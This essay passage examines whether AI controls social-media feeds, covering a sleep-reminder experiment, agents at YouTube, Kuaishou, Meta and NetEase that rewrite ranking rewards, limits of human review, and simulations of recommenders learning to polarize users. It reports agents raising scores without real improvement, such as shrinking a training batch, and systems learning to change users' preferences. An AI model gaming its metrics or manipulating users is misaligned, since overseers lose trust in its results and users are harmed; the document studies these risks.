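The experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed gives more direct evidence of a ranking system working against an intervention. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the Chinese app ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The company randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small constant to the scores of the reminder videos, which made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The boost ended for each user once they had been shown one reminder.

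The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Those averages include the large majority who received no reminder. Among people who received one only because they were in the campaign group, the estimated increase in night use was about 93%.

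Total use remained about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign of boosted reminders ended, and then the difference disappeared. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign accidentally improved the ranking system's estimates of some users' interest in celebrities. The system had been showing these users less celebrity content than they wanted, and because they rarely saw any, it had little data to correct the error. The reminders showed them celebrities, and the system learned from their responses. Without the campaign, the system might have kept underestimating their interest.

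Changes in people's feeds fit this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9%, sports by 1.3% and celebrity entertainment by 0.6%, while books fell by 2.4%. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Subjects generally gained more if people who liked celebrity content had already tended to see them before the experiment. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video ranking system.

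Since the company assigned users at random, the campaign very probably caused the extra use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not observe the system being updated and used changes in feeds to infer what it had learned. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. Better recommendations could explain this, but the researchers cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the app. Their theory predicted the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

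Even if the explanation is right, the model's aim came from the company. Luo and colleagues report that the platform's business goals determine the weights in its scoring formula, and that engagement is its main business measure. The company asked people to go to bed while running a system built to hold their attention. It did not test stronger measures, such as closing the app at 1 a.m. or giving late-night viewing no value in the score. So although the campaign failed at its stated purpose, the company may still have been able to reduce night use.

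### Whether competition leaves owners a choice

Companies might be technically able to change their feeds but unable to afford it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a more general version of this argument, that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and governments without any AI seizing power. People now influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from workers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaced most human work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

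Competition drives the process, even if nobody wants the final outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that let AI make more decisions, because AI will decide faster and better. AI is also cheap to copy and faces fewer regulations than human labour. As companies come to expect automation, they have less reason to train people, which makes automation even more attractive.

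Most of the paper is about AI systems far more capable than a feed's ranking system, although it cites recommendation algorithms as an early example of technology that makes content more addictive. Applied to social media, the competition argument has four premises:

1. Platforms compete for people's time, and for the advertising money that follows it.
2. A ranking system that pursues engagement freely holds more of people's time than one that its owner restrains.
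3. A company that restrains its system therefore loses users and revenue to its rivals.
4. These losses are large enough to force the company to give up the restraint or go out of business.

If all four are true, replacing a platform's owner would make little lasting difference to its feed.

Platforms compete for people's time. Narayanan attributes Instagram's and Facebook's shift towards algorithmic recommendations partly to TikTok's success, and he thinks no mainstream platform could realistically offer only a chronological feed. Users still had some power over the outcome, as Instagram withdrew some of its changes after they provoked an outcry in 2022.

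There is also evidence that restraint can reduce engagement. In early 2021, according to Narayanan, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognise the bad ones. Ranking those posts lower reduced objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. Over longer periods, the relationship can reverse. Facebook found that sending people more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, so a short test would have wrongly favoured sending more.

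The evidence is weakest for the claim that platforms lose heavily to rivals when they show restraint. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because its own figures showed fewer visits, and the accounts of this decision do not show that a competitor gained those visits. The company was not close to failure either, with nearly three billion users and $86 billion in revenue in 2020. Its employees did worry that people might eventually leave, but many users had friends on Facebook whom they could not easily take elsewhere. Facebook could have afforded the loss, so weakening the model was a choice, even if competition made that choice more tempting.

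Companies have also accepted some losses. Facebook made the 2018 change even though it expected people to spend less time on its platform. It limited the boost for widely reshared civic and health posts in 2020, and reduced the role of predicted comments and shares for political posts in 2021. YouTube gave up a measure it knew how to increase when it switched from clicks to watch time in 2012.

A defender of the competition argument can reply that these companies exchanged one kind of engagement for another. YouTube wanted longer viewing, and Facebook wanted more comments and daily users, which it partly got. The 2018 change is therefore poor evidence that Facebook would put its users' well-being ahead of its business. The later changes to political ranking are better evidence, because a Facebook vice president said that the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for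 political posts. But these posts are only part of the feed, and the company was already under heavy criticism.

Musk's reported boost is a different kind of counterexample, because it served neither users nor, in any obvious way, the company's profits. Zoë Schiffer, one of the Platformer reporters, said on a podcast quoted by Mollman that Musk was more concerned about his declining popularity than about the billions of dollars Twitter was losing. If she is right, competition did not stop Musk from making the feed worse for personal reasons. Competition might have stopped him eventually, but an owner with enough money can ignore it for a long time.

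Feeds also depend on people in a way that the future economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* would not. A ranking system learns from human reactions, and advertisers pay to reach human customers. If everyone found a feed unbearable and left, the business would collapse. The wider scenario also rests on assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. For today's platforms, competition seems to limit how much engagement owners will give up, but it leaves them considerable freedom over what to promote and how.

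### Intervening and getting the intended result

An owner's power to intervene is clearest when the desired result depends directly on the ranking. Musk reportedly wanted his posts to appear on more screens, and engineers could check within hours whether they did. But a multiplier could not make people more interested in the posts. The week before, Platformer reported, Musk had dismissed an engineer who told him that his posts were getting fewer views partly because public interest in him had fallen.

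Facebook's aims in 2018 were less directly connected to its ranking. The company could count comments within days, but it was much harder to measure whether friendships grew stronger. Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted once they saw what the new system rewarded. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

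Facebook's fixes could go wrong in the same way. Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to be harmful. The weight of a comment remained high, and he suspects that this helped posts designed to start arguments, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. It is unclear from the public documents whether it did.

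Companies usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, giving the new ranking to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works well for clicks and for how often people open the app over the next few days. Effects that take six months are harder to detect, because few tests run that long and the company makes many other changes in the meantime. Tests may miss effects on a whole society entirely. If a new ranking made a country's politics angrier, people who still had the old ranking would live in that angrier country too, so the test could find little difference between the groups.

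## AI agents that redesign the ranking system

At several companies, language models now do much of the work of the engineers who build ranking systems. They run as AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own, for example by writing code, starting a training run and reading the results. Some of these agents rewrite the objective that a ranking system is trained to optimize. People chose that objective at Facebook and X, which was a main reason to doubt that AI controls the feed. The new agents are therefore the strongest recent evidence that it does.

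### Two loops at YouTube

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe agents they built at Google for YouTube. The agents use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google language model. They work mainly on the model that ranks videos for the watch page, where suggestions appear next to the video someone is watching. Unlike X's ranker, this model uses reinforcement learning, so it estimates the reward a ranking will bring over time.

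Improving such a model involves two problems. The first is training, which means finding the parameters θ that best fit the recorded data D, given a design Φ:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises Loss(D; θ, Φ)

The design includes the model's architecture, its training method and the definition of the reward. The second problem is to choose the design:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), within limits on cost

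M stands for the business results YouTube ultimately wants, which Wang and colleagues call "north star" metrics but do not specify. Software has long handled the first problem. Engineers used to handle the second, but agents now do most of that work.

An offline agent starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes to propose designs, schedule training or score results. It works with recorded data, so users do not see its trials. Each proposal contains a short explanation and a change to about ten lines of a model definition of roughly a thousand lines. Three specialised versions of the agent work on the training method, the architecture and the reward. A single agent that had to read all the code began to make things up. The engineers had to ask explicitly for bold ideas because the agent otherwise tended to make tiny changes, such as moving a setting from 0.1 to 0.11.

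Once a day, an online agent ranks the designs tried so far and picks the best few to test on real users. It then trains those models, assigns them live traffic, collects the results and ends tests of designs that have fallen out of the top group. Its instructions list the business metrics in order of importance and set limits, such as how far a particular metric may rise.

Both agents share a record called the Experiment Journal, which holds every design they have tried, its offline score and any live test results. If a kind of design scores well offline but fails with users, the offline agent can avoid it in future. When Wang and colleagues removed this history in a test on training methods, the agent's proposals became much worse.

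Engineers now only give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics that the online agent has collected. The team ran roughly one to ten experiments a week by hand and runs about a hundred with the agents, although Wang and colleagues do not say how many of those reach users. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

### Rewriting the objective

The agent that works on YouTube's reward begins by searching user logs for patterns. It might find that people spend longer on videos that viewers share. It then writes a new reward and trains a model on it. To judge which reward is better, the agent checks how well each model's predictions match behaviour that YouTube values, such as watching a video for a long time. Comparing training errors would not show this, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. A model that predicts only clicks, for example,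 will usually make smaller errors than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction.

One of the agent's successful rewards multiplied the existing formula by a new factor:

Old reward = (A + B) × C

New reward = N × (A + B) × C

N depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues do not disclose the other terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two viewings each scored 10 under the old formula, and that N is 1 for an active viewer and 0.5 for someone who has left a video running. The viewings now score 10 and 5, so the ranker learns to give a higher rank to videos that keep people active.

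In a live test, the new reward raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the metric for the page itself by 0.17%. The agents also spent two weeks tuning four numbers in the reward and improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

Agents have changed the ranking formula of a main feed as well. Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentX*, describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In one case, the task was to increase watch time without harming other measures. The agents proposed favouring videos that people share, save or replay:

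Score = B × (1 + βP)

B is an existing relevance score, P measures the sharing, saving and replaying, and β sets how much P counts. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which could have been chance. An evaluation agent suggested that the formula was also promoting bait. The agents then wrote a second version:

Score = B′ × (1 + βᵤ × max(P − τ, 0))

The new base score B′ weights watch time more heavily, βᵤ depends on how active the user is, and only the part of P above a threshold τ counts. If τ were 0.4, a video with P = 0.3 would get no boost, while a video with P = 0.9 would get a boost based on the 0.5 above the threshold. This version raised watch time by 0.071%.

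In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve a Google retrieval model, which finds candidate items before another model ranks them. The agents completed 41 training runs in about two days. The most useful change they found was to give longer viewings more weight during training. In a live test, the best model raised user satisfaction by 3.77%, but *RecEvolve* does not explain how satisfaction was measured or give a margin of error.

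### How much the agents have improved

The percentages are small because these systems are already well tuned. On average, the changes made by YouTube's agents beat 64% of the team's launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the metric for the page. At Kuaishou, the changes that qualified for launch on the main feed during a three-week trial raised time in the app by a total of 0.561%, or about 20 seconds a day for someone who uses it for an hour a day.

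Meta's agents achieved a gain of similar size outside the feed by improving the ranking of suggested searches, which appear when a user taps the search bar (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026, *MLE Agents*). Over 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a live test, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

The new model also made the page appear more slowly. The score the agents were optimizing did not include speed, so it did not penalize the delay. Engineers could still weigh the delay against the extra searches, since they kept control of the live test and the final review.

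They had also written the score themselves:

Score = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The downstream error measures how badly the model predicts what people do after they click, so lower is better. In an earlier campaign, the agents had worked towards a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for obvious searches. Improvements on that measure often failed to help real users, so the engineers replaced it. They also redirected the agents after eight attempts in a row to tune the training method had failed.

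Companies are using similar agents elsewhere. Meta (2026) has built one to carry out the whole cycle of improving its ad-ranking models. At the Chinese company NetEase, agents have become the main way of improving two feeds in its gaming-community app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed evaluations there and nine sets of changes that reached a formal launch review.

### Scores that rise without an improvement

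An agent that tries to raise a score may do so without improving the model. In a separate session with Google's RecEvolve agents, the model learned by picking the right item out of a batch that also contained wrong ones. The agents cut the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000, which made the task easier because there were fewer wrong items to rule out. The score rose, but the model was no better at finding what people wanted. People eventually noticed and reversed the change.

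A change can also appear to improve a model by chance. NetEase's software compares each new model with the current one and can keep a change after a single successful run. The changed model then becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Zhang and colleagues call this risk a "KEEP ratchet" because lucky results can accumulate and look like steady progress.

Suppose the agents test 1,000 useless changes, and random variation makes 2% of them appear to improve the score by at least 0.001. The software would keep those 20 changes and record a total gain of at least 0.02, even though nothing had improved. NetEase's software kept about 4% of changes in one feed and 5% in the other, and its records cannot show how many of those were real improvements. Engineers still choose which models go into live tests, so for now a false improvement mainly wastes work.

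Meta's agents train a control run alongside each group of candidates to show how much scores vary by chance. A change must beat the control by 0.0005, which is about the average difference between past control runs. If those differences follow a bell curve, a useless change would pass about one time in five, so many of the 325 accepted changes may have done nothing. But the final model's total improvement was about 45 times the threshold, and it increased searches in the live test.

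### Where the ideas come from

In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how inventive such agents are. They gave agents six recommendation tasks, each with a strong existing model, one graphics processor, twelve hours and no internet access. The agents improved on the original model in 35 of 42 combinations of task and agent, with an average gain of 16.1% across all 42.

Most of the gains came from ordinary engineering. Of 4,425 experiments, 59% combined the predictions of several models and 26.2% tuned existing settings. Only 8.3% changed the core algorithm, including 1% that changed the training objective. Tian and colleagues used a language model to sort the experiments, so these shares are approximate.

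They then gave one agent a collection of ideas from research papers and competitions. Its scores were on average about 14% higher than when it worked in the usual way. Asking it to brainstorm and choose among its own ideas helped much less. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the lowest average performance of the three language models when each ran in its best setup, so stronger models may need less help.

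The live systems fit this pattern fairly well. Meta's agents found several designs that the company's engineers had never tried, but the agents could search published research for them. RecEvolve's agents ran out of good ideas after their best run and went back to small adjustments. YouTube's agents rewrote the objective, but engineers had built one of the agents for that purpose. These systems provide little evidence that agents tend to change the objective without being asked.

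### Who decides what

The table separates the company's top-level goal from the objective the model learns. In systems that do not use reinforcement learning, the training objective or ranking formula serves as the reward.

| System | Who sets the top-level goal? | Who writes the reward? | Who approves a launch? | Who can roll back a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People, by ranking the business metrics | Agents | Engineers review the metrics, but agents start the live tests | Agents can end live tests; no procedure published for full launches |
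| Meta search suggestions | Engineers | Engineers write the score; agents can change the training objective | Engineers | Agents can undo trial changes; engineers can rebuild earlier versions |
| Google's RecEvolve | Engineers, through the existing metrics | Agents can change the training objective | Not published | Agents undo failed trials; people reversed the batch-size change |
| Kuaishou's AgentX | Staff, through business targets and limits | Agents write ranking formulas within set limits | People approve ideas before live tests, and a launch review follows | Agents can discard a change; monitoring can stop a rollout |
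| NetEase's AutoLR | Engineers | Engineers write the score; agents can change the training objective within limits | Engineers | Software rejects failed trials; no procedure published for full launches |

People set the top-level goal in all five systems. The systems differ most in how a change reaches users. YouTube's online agent can put a new design in front of people before an engineer has reviewed the results. At Meta and NetEase, engineers decide what enters a live test. At Kuaishou, a person approves the idea before agents write the code and run the test.

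### Whether writing the reward counts as control

The argument that AI controls the feed starts with the ranker, which is trained to maximize its reward, whatever its owners want. A company's metrics leave open many possible rewards, and YouTube's agents could combine about a hundred signals to build one. Suppose two rewards would raise the company's main metric equally, one by promoting calm tutorials and the other by promoting quarrels. If executives chose only the metric and an agent picks the reward, the agent decides between tutorials and quarrels, which matters to millions of people. Wang and colleagues themselves say the agent can "redefine the business logic of success".

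However, a reward proposed by an agent is kept only if it improves the metrics that people have chosen. If executives prioritized a different metric, the agents would look for different rewards. The reward is therefore only a means of improving the company's metrics. YouTube has delegated this work and could take it back. The new reward is also short code that an engineer can read and edit, which makes it much easier to inspect than the parameters of a neural network.

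The delegation argument is stronger on who controls the platform, but the choice between the tutorials and the quarrels remains. An engineer who designed a reward might notice that it promoted quarrels and reject it, even if the metric improved. An agent has much less reason to do so unless its instructions mention quarrels, just as Meta's agents had no reason to protect page speed. Companies that hand this work to agents may therefore lose some human judgement that they never wrote down as a goal.

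### What a final review can catch

An engineer who reviewed a hundred experiments in a forty-hour week would have 24 minutes for each, compared with four hours each if there were only ten. In 24 minutes, it would be hard to study the change, look for harm that the metrics miss and ask for further tests.

Most experiments never need a launch decision. At NetEase, 1,586 evaluations led to only nine launch reviews. At Kuaishou, 374 ideas over three weeks produced ten changes that qualified for launch, between three and four a week. A team could examine that many carefully, so the volume of experiments doesn't by itself make the final review meaningless.

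Testing more changes produces more lucky results. If agents put a hundred useless changes into live tests, two or three would probably show a statistically significant gain at the usual 95% level. A reviewer who looked only at the gain could not tell them from real improvements, but repeating the tests would rule out most of them.

Small changes can also add up. Forty launches that each raised a metric by 0.05% would together raise it by about 2%. Each change might look harmless, but together they could alter the feed in a way no reviewer had considered. A company could check for this by keeping some users on an older version and comparing them with users on the current one after a year.

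Approving ideas in advance has limits too. At Kuaishou, this check seems to have mostly prevented scheduling conflicts. The company rejected 268 of its agents' 374 ideas before any coding began. In 64.7% of those cases, the setting that the agent wanted to change was unavailable, usually because another experiment was using it. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, were rejected because the reasoning was weak or the change might harm a protected measure. Of the 100 ideas that then reached live tests, 90 did not qualify for launch. Predicting success is hard for people as well, since only about 5% of the ideas that Kuaishou's engineers develop by hand reach launch.

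Companies also have reasons to reduce human review. Lao and colleagues estimate that each Kuaishou agent worker added 3.7 times as much app time per week as an engineer. Similar gains at rival companies would add to the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Zhang and colleagues say their long-term aim is to automate live testing and launches too.

For now, reviewers appear to do more than approve whatever the agents recommend. In a separate Kuaishou study, 22 models designed by agents went into live tests. Five produced good results, but only two of those qualified for launch. Lao and colleagues do not say why the other three did not qualify, so it is unclear whether reviewers were protecting users or had technical objections. YouTube has published no comparable figure, so outsiders cannot tell how often its engineers reject a change that improves the metrics.

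## Whether a ranking system gains by changing its users

A ranking system can raise engagement by finding posts that suit a user better or, in principle, by changing the user into someone easier to suit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that feeds already change users in this way, without anyone at the companies having planned it. If he is right, executives who chose only an objective, such as clicks, also caused changes in what people want.

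### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about controlling AI, Russell argued that a system can get more clicks by changing its users than by just showing them what they like to click on. Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes the central passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures and added that no dictator in history had been as successful at changing what people take in.

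The argument has five premises:

1. The system learns to maximize a user's clicks over time.
2. The posts it shows can change what the user wants to click on.
3. A more predictable user clicks more, because the system can choose posts more accurately.
4. People with more extreme political views are more predictable.
5. The system's training can pick up the link between changing users and getting more clicks.

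Therefore, the system learns to make its users more extreme.

A ranking system could learn to change its users by trial and error, because training strengthens whatever brings in more reward. It doesn't have to understand politics or know that its users have minds.

A user is valuable to a ranking system if they will almost certainly click on something the system can identify. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Suppose one person clicks on half the posts about each of ten topics, while another clicks on 90% of the posts about one topic and ignores the other nine. The second person likes far less of what the platform offers, but a system that knows their topic can get 0.9 clicks per post from them, compared with 0.5 from the first person.

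### A worked example

Suppose a feed has two types of post. A user clicks on type A with probability 0.5 and on type B with probability 0.3. Each time the feed shows B, there is a 0.2 chance that the user's probability of clicking on B rises permanently to 0.9.

If the feed always shows B, the user is still unchanged at step t with probability 0.8^(t−1), so the chance of a click at that step is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8^(t−1). Adding this up over T steps gives the expected total:

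Clicks from always showing B = 0.9T − 3 × (1 − 0.8^T)

Always showing A simply earns 0.5T.

| Number of steps | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

With the same user and objective, a system that plans three steps ahead does better with A, while one that plans six or more steps ahead does better with B. The incentive to change the user therefore depends on the planning horizon, or how far ahead the system counts rewards.

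Whether the system gains also depends on how easily people change. If each showing of B had only a 0.02 chance of changing the user, B would not overtake A until the 45th step. Ease of change also matters for a reinforcement learner that has no fixed end point but gives later rewards less weight. If q is the chance that one showing of B changes the user, always showing B beats always showing A only when the discount γ is greater than 1/(1 + 2q). This threshold is about 0.71 when q is 0.2, and about 0.96 when q is 0.02.

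The example leaves out user resistance. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice their opinions drifting. Whenever such a person's opinion has moved too far from where it started, they cut their chance of clicking by a fixed factor. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions stay far enough from that starting point, the person eventually stops clicking, and the feed can then affect them only through friends who still click. A system that planned far enough ahead would count the lost clicks against any gain from changing people.

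### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, to show where the incentive comes from. One route runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour and then to the reward. Designers intend this route, since a good recommendation gets a click.

The diagram also includes the user's opinions, which the system cannot observe. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect later clicks, and recommendations may affect opinions, which creates a second route from a recommendation to the reward, through the user's opinions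 and later behaviour. Engineers cannot easily remove this route, because the system needs the record of past clicks to learn anything.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this second route "user tampering". It is *learnable* if the system could gain more by changing the user's opinions. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

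Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, to see whether a system would change its users to get more clicks. The system made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, showing left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's posts later, up to a 75% chance. They based this rule loosely on research showing that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

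The system learned through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's views. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to shift the centrist, because the rule gave it no way to polarize that user. The pattern also appeared with users who were not in the training.

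A much simpler system received about as much reward. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced tampering even though a safer method did nearly as well. It also suggests that tampering added little reward in this simulation. The result shows that a standard learning method can discover tampering when tampering increases reward, but the designers built the simulation so that it would.

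### Predicting and penalizing changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes checking a new recommender for such effects before launch. Its method is to predict how the recommender would change people's tastes, compare those changes with ones that seem safe, and train the recommender to avoid the rest.

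The prediction comes from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. A transformer learns to infer a person's current tastes from this history, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. It can then simulate how the person would respond to a new recommender. It predicts a choice, adds that choice to the history, updates its estimate of the person's tastes, and repeats.

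Since nobody has a full list of good and bad changes, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues define two kinds of "safe shifts". The first is no change from the person's initial tastes. The second is the change that would have happened under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for natural drift. They then score each chosen item against the person's current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have had under the random recommender, so an item that suits only their current tastes scores well on just one of the three.

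The method was tested on simulated users whose choices were less random when they had certain tastes. A recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average total scores for recommenders that learned directly from the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
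| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty got the most engagement, but on average people would initially have slightly disliked what they ended up choosing. It also drove almost everyone to the same tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the other two scores to the training objective prevented most of the change, but it reduced the reinforcement learner's engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a company that measures success by engagement.

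The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on predicted users, as it would have to in practice. The sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Real people would be harder to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change tastes, and that real settings may differ.

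### How far ahead real systems plan

Russell's argument applies only to systems that count later clicks, but many feeds use simpler methods. X's published formula scores each post by the predicted reaction to that post alone. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *RecoMind* that large recommenders commonly predict immediate feedback and that few companies have deployed reinforcement learning at that scale.

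Their own system, developed at Pinterest, plans only until the user leaves the app. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. It trained on a simulated user, whose reactions came from an existing model that predicts immediate feedback. The simulation described each user by a fixed profile and a list of recent recommendations and responses. The system could learn that one video makes the next more appealing, but it couldn't learn how a user's outlook gradually changes, because the simulation didn't include such changes.

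YouTube has planned over longer periods. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week live test in which engineers replaced the homepage ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over several visits, up to a set number of days. People spent more time per session. The test measured engagement, not tastes, so the extra time could have come from better choices of videos, from changes in the viewers, or from both. YouTube trained another recommender, which was one part of a larger system, on discounted future reward and judged it by viewing time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The ranker on YouTube's watch page, which AI agents now help to redesign, also uses reinforcement learning.

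Even a system that counts future rewards may give little weight to those more than a short time away. On an app where people see 400 videos a day, a discount factor of 0.99 per video would reduce the weight of a click one day later to about 2% of an immediate click's. YouTube's 2019 test avoided this by basing the discount on the time between visits.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) goes further and values a recommendation by all the reward the listener is expected to bring from then on. The method assumes that the existing system will make every other recommendation, now and in future. It could favour a programme that starts a lasting habit, but unlike the simulated tampering, it does not plan early recommendations to prepare the listener for later ones.

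### Whether training can detect slow changes

A long horizon helps little if the system cannot identify which recommendations caused a later change. Someone who sees 400 videos a day sees 12,000 in a month. If that person then starts watching more political videos, any of the 12,000 might have contributed, and so might an election or a new friend.

Pinterest's engineers met this problem when they tried to increase the number of people who keep coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to particular recommendations. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model that used a single day's behaviour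 to predict who would do so had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. Given one person who became more active and one who did not, it would rank them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The engineers therefore trained the ranker on actions that happen soon after a recommendation and tend to precede a return visit, rather than directly on return visits. Pinterest now rewards actions such as saving a picture, and penalizes pictures that people open and close within a second. This training is less likely to produce a ranker that slowly changes people, because the reward arrives long before the change would. Such changes could still happen, since people who save more pictures may develop new tastes.

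Companies can detect slow effects more easily than an individual ranker can. The sleep-reminder experiment compared groups large enough to reveal a difference of about 1% in total use weeks later. Such a test can establish that one version of a feed has a lasting effect, but a ranker can't easily use the result to choose which of thousands of videos to show next.

### Whether extreme users are more predictable

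The claim that extreme users are more predictable is plausible for political posts. Strong partisans may click on almost anything that makes their side look good and ignore the rest. But politics is only part of most feeds, and a user devoted to gardening could be just as predictable.

Neither simulation tests the claim. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strongly left-wing user started by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and the centrist on 40% of centrist posts, so the two users were equally rewarding to the system at first. The system gained by polarizing the left-wing user because the rule allowed that user's click rate to rise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose which tastes would make their simulated users less random, and those tastes had no political meaning.

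The Pinterest results give some reason to doubt that narrow interests are the most profitable. After accounting for how much people saw, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues found that those who engaged deeply with several categories were more likely to become regular users, while those who browsed many categories lightly were less likely to. These are correlations on a site for sharing pictures, so they may not hold for political content. Still, they suggest that a ranking system designed to attract regular visitors there would gain more from encouraging several strong interests than a single obsession.

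To test the claim, a platform could compare users who hold extreme views with users who hold moderate ones. It would need to measure both how accurately its system predicts each group's clicks and how often each group clicks.

### The search for evidence

In April 2021, Freitas-Groff asked publicly for evidence that recommenders were already changing preferences in the way Russell described. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do so but doubted that current ones did. Changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable might be too small to distinguish from noise. It might also be tiny compared with the gain from showing people posts they already want.

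Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing preferences from giving people information. If YouTube introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel, they may watch many more of its videos. A system could have an incentive to do this, but the viewer may have wanted that kind of video all along.

The most concrete lead was *Horizon* (2018), which describes Facebook's use of reinforcement learning for notifications. It is evidence that a large platform had used a method capable of planning ahead, but not that the method had changed anyone's preferences. The essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalization, but in a note added in October 2021 it called the evidence for such harms "quite weak and speculative".

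Since then, researchers have made the theory much more precise, but the clearest examples of a system learning to change its users still come from simulations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Experiments with real users can show whether a feed changed them, but not whether the system chose its posts because of that effect.

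Click records can also be interpreted in several ways. The sleep-reminder campaign led people to watch more, probably because the system detected an interest they already had. Systems can be wrong about people's interests, too. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's feed treated outrage as interest. Someone who gets more infuriating posts for this reason may not have changed.

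### Incentive, learned policy and side effect

Three claims are easily confused: that a ranking system has an incentive to change its users, that it learned a policy because that policy changes them, and that it changes them as a side effect of something else.

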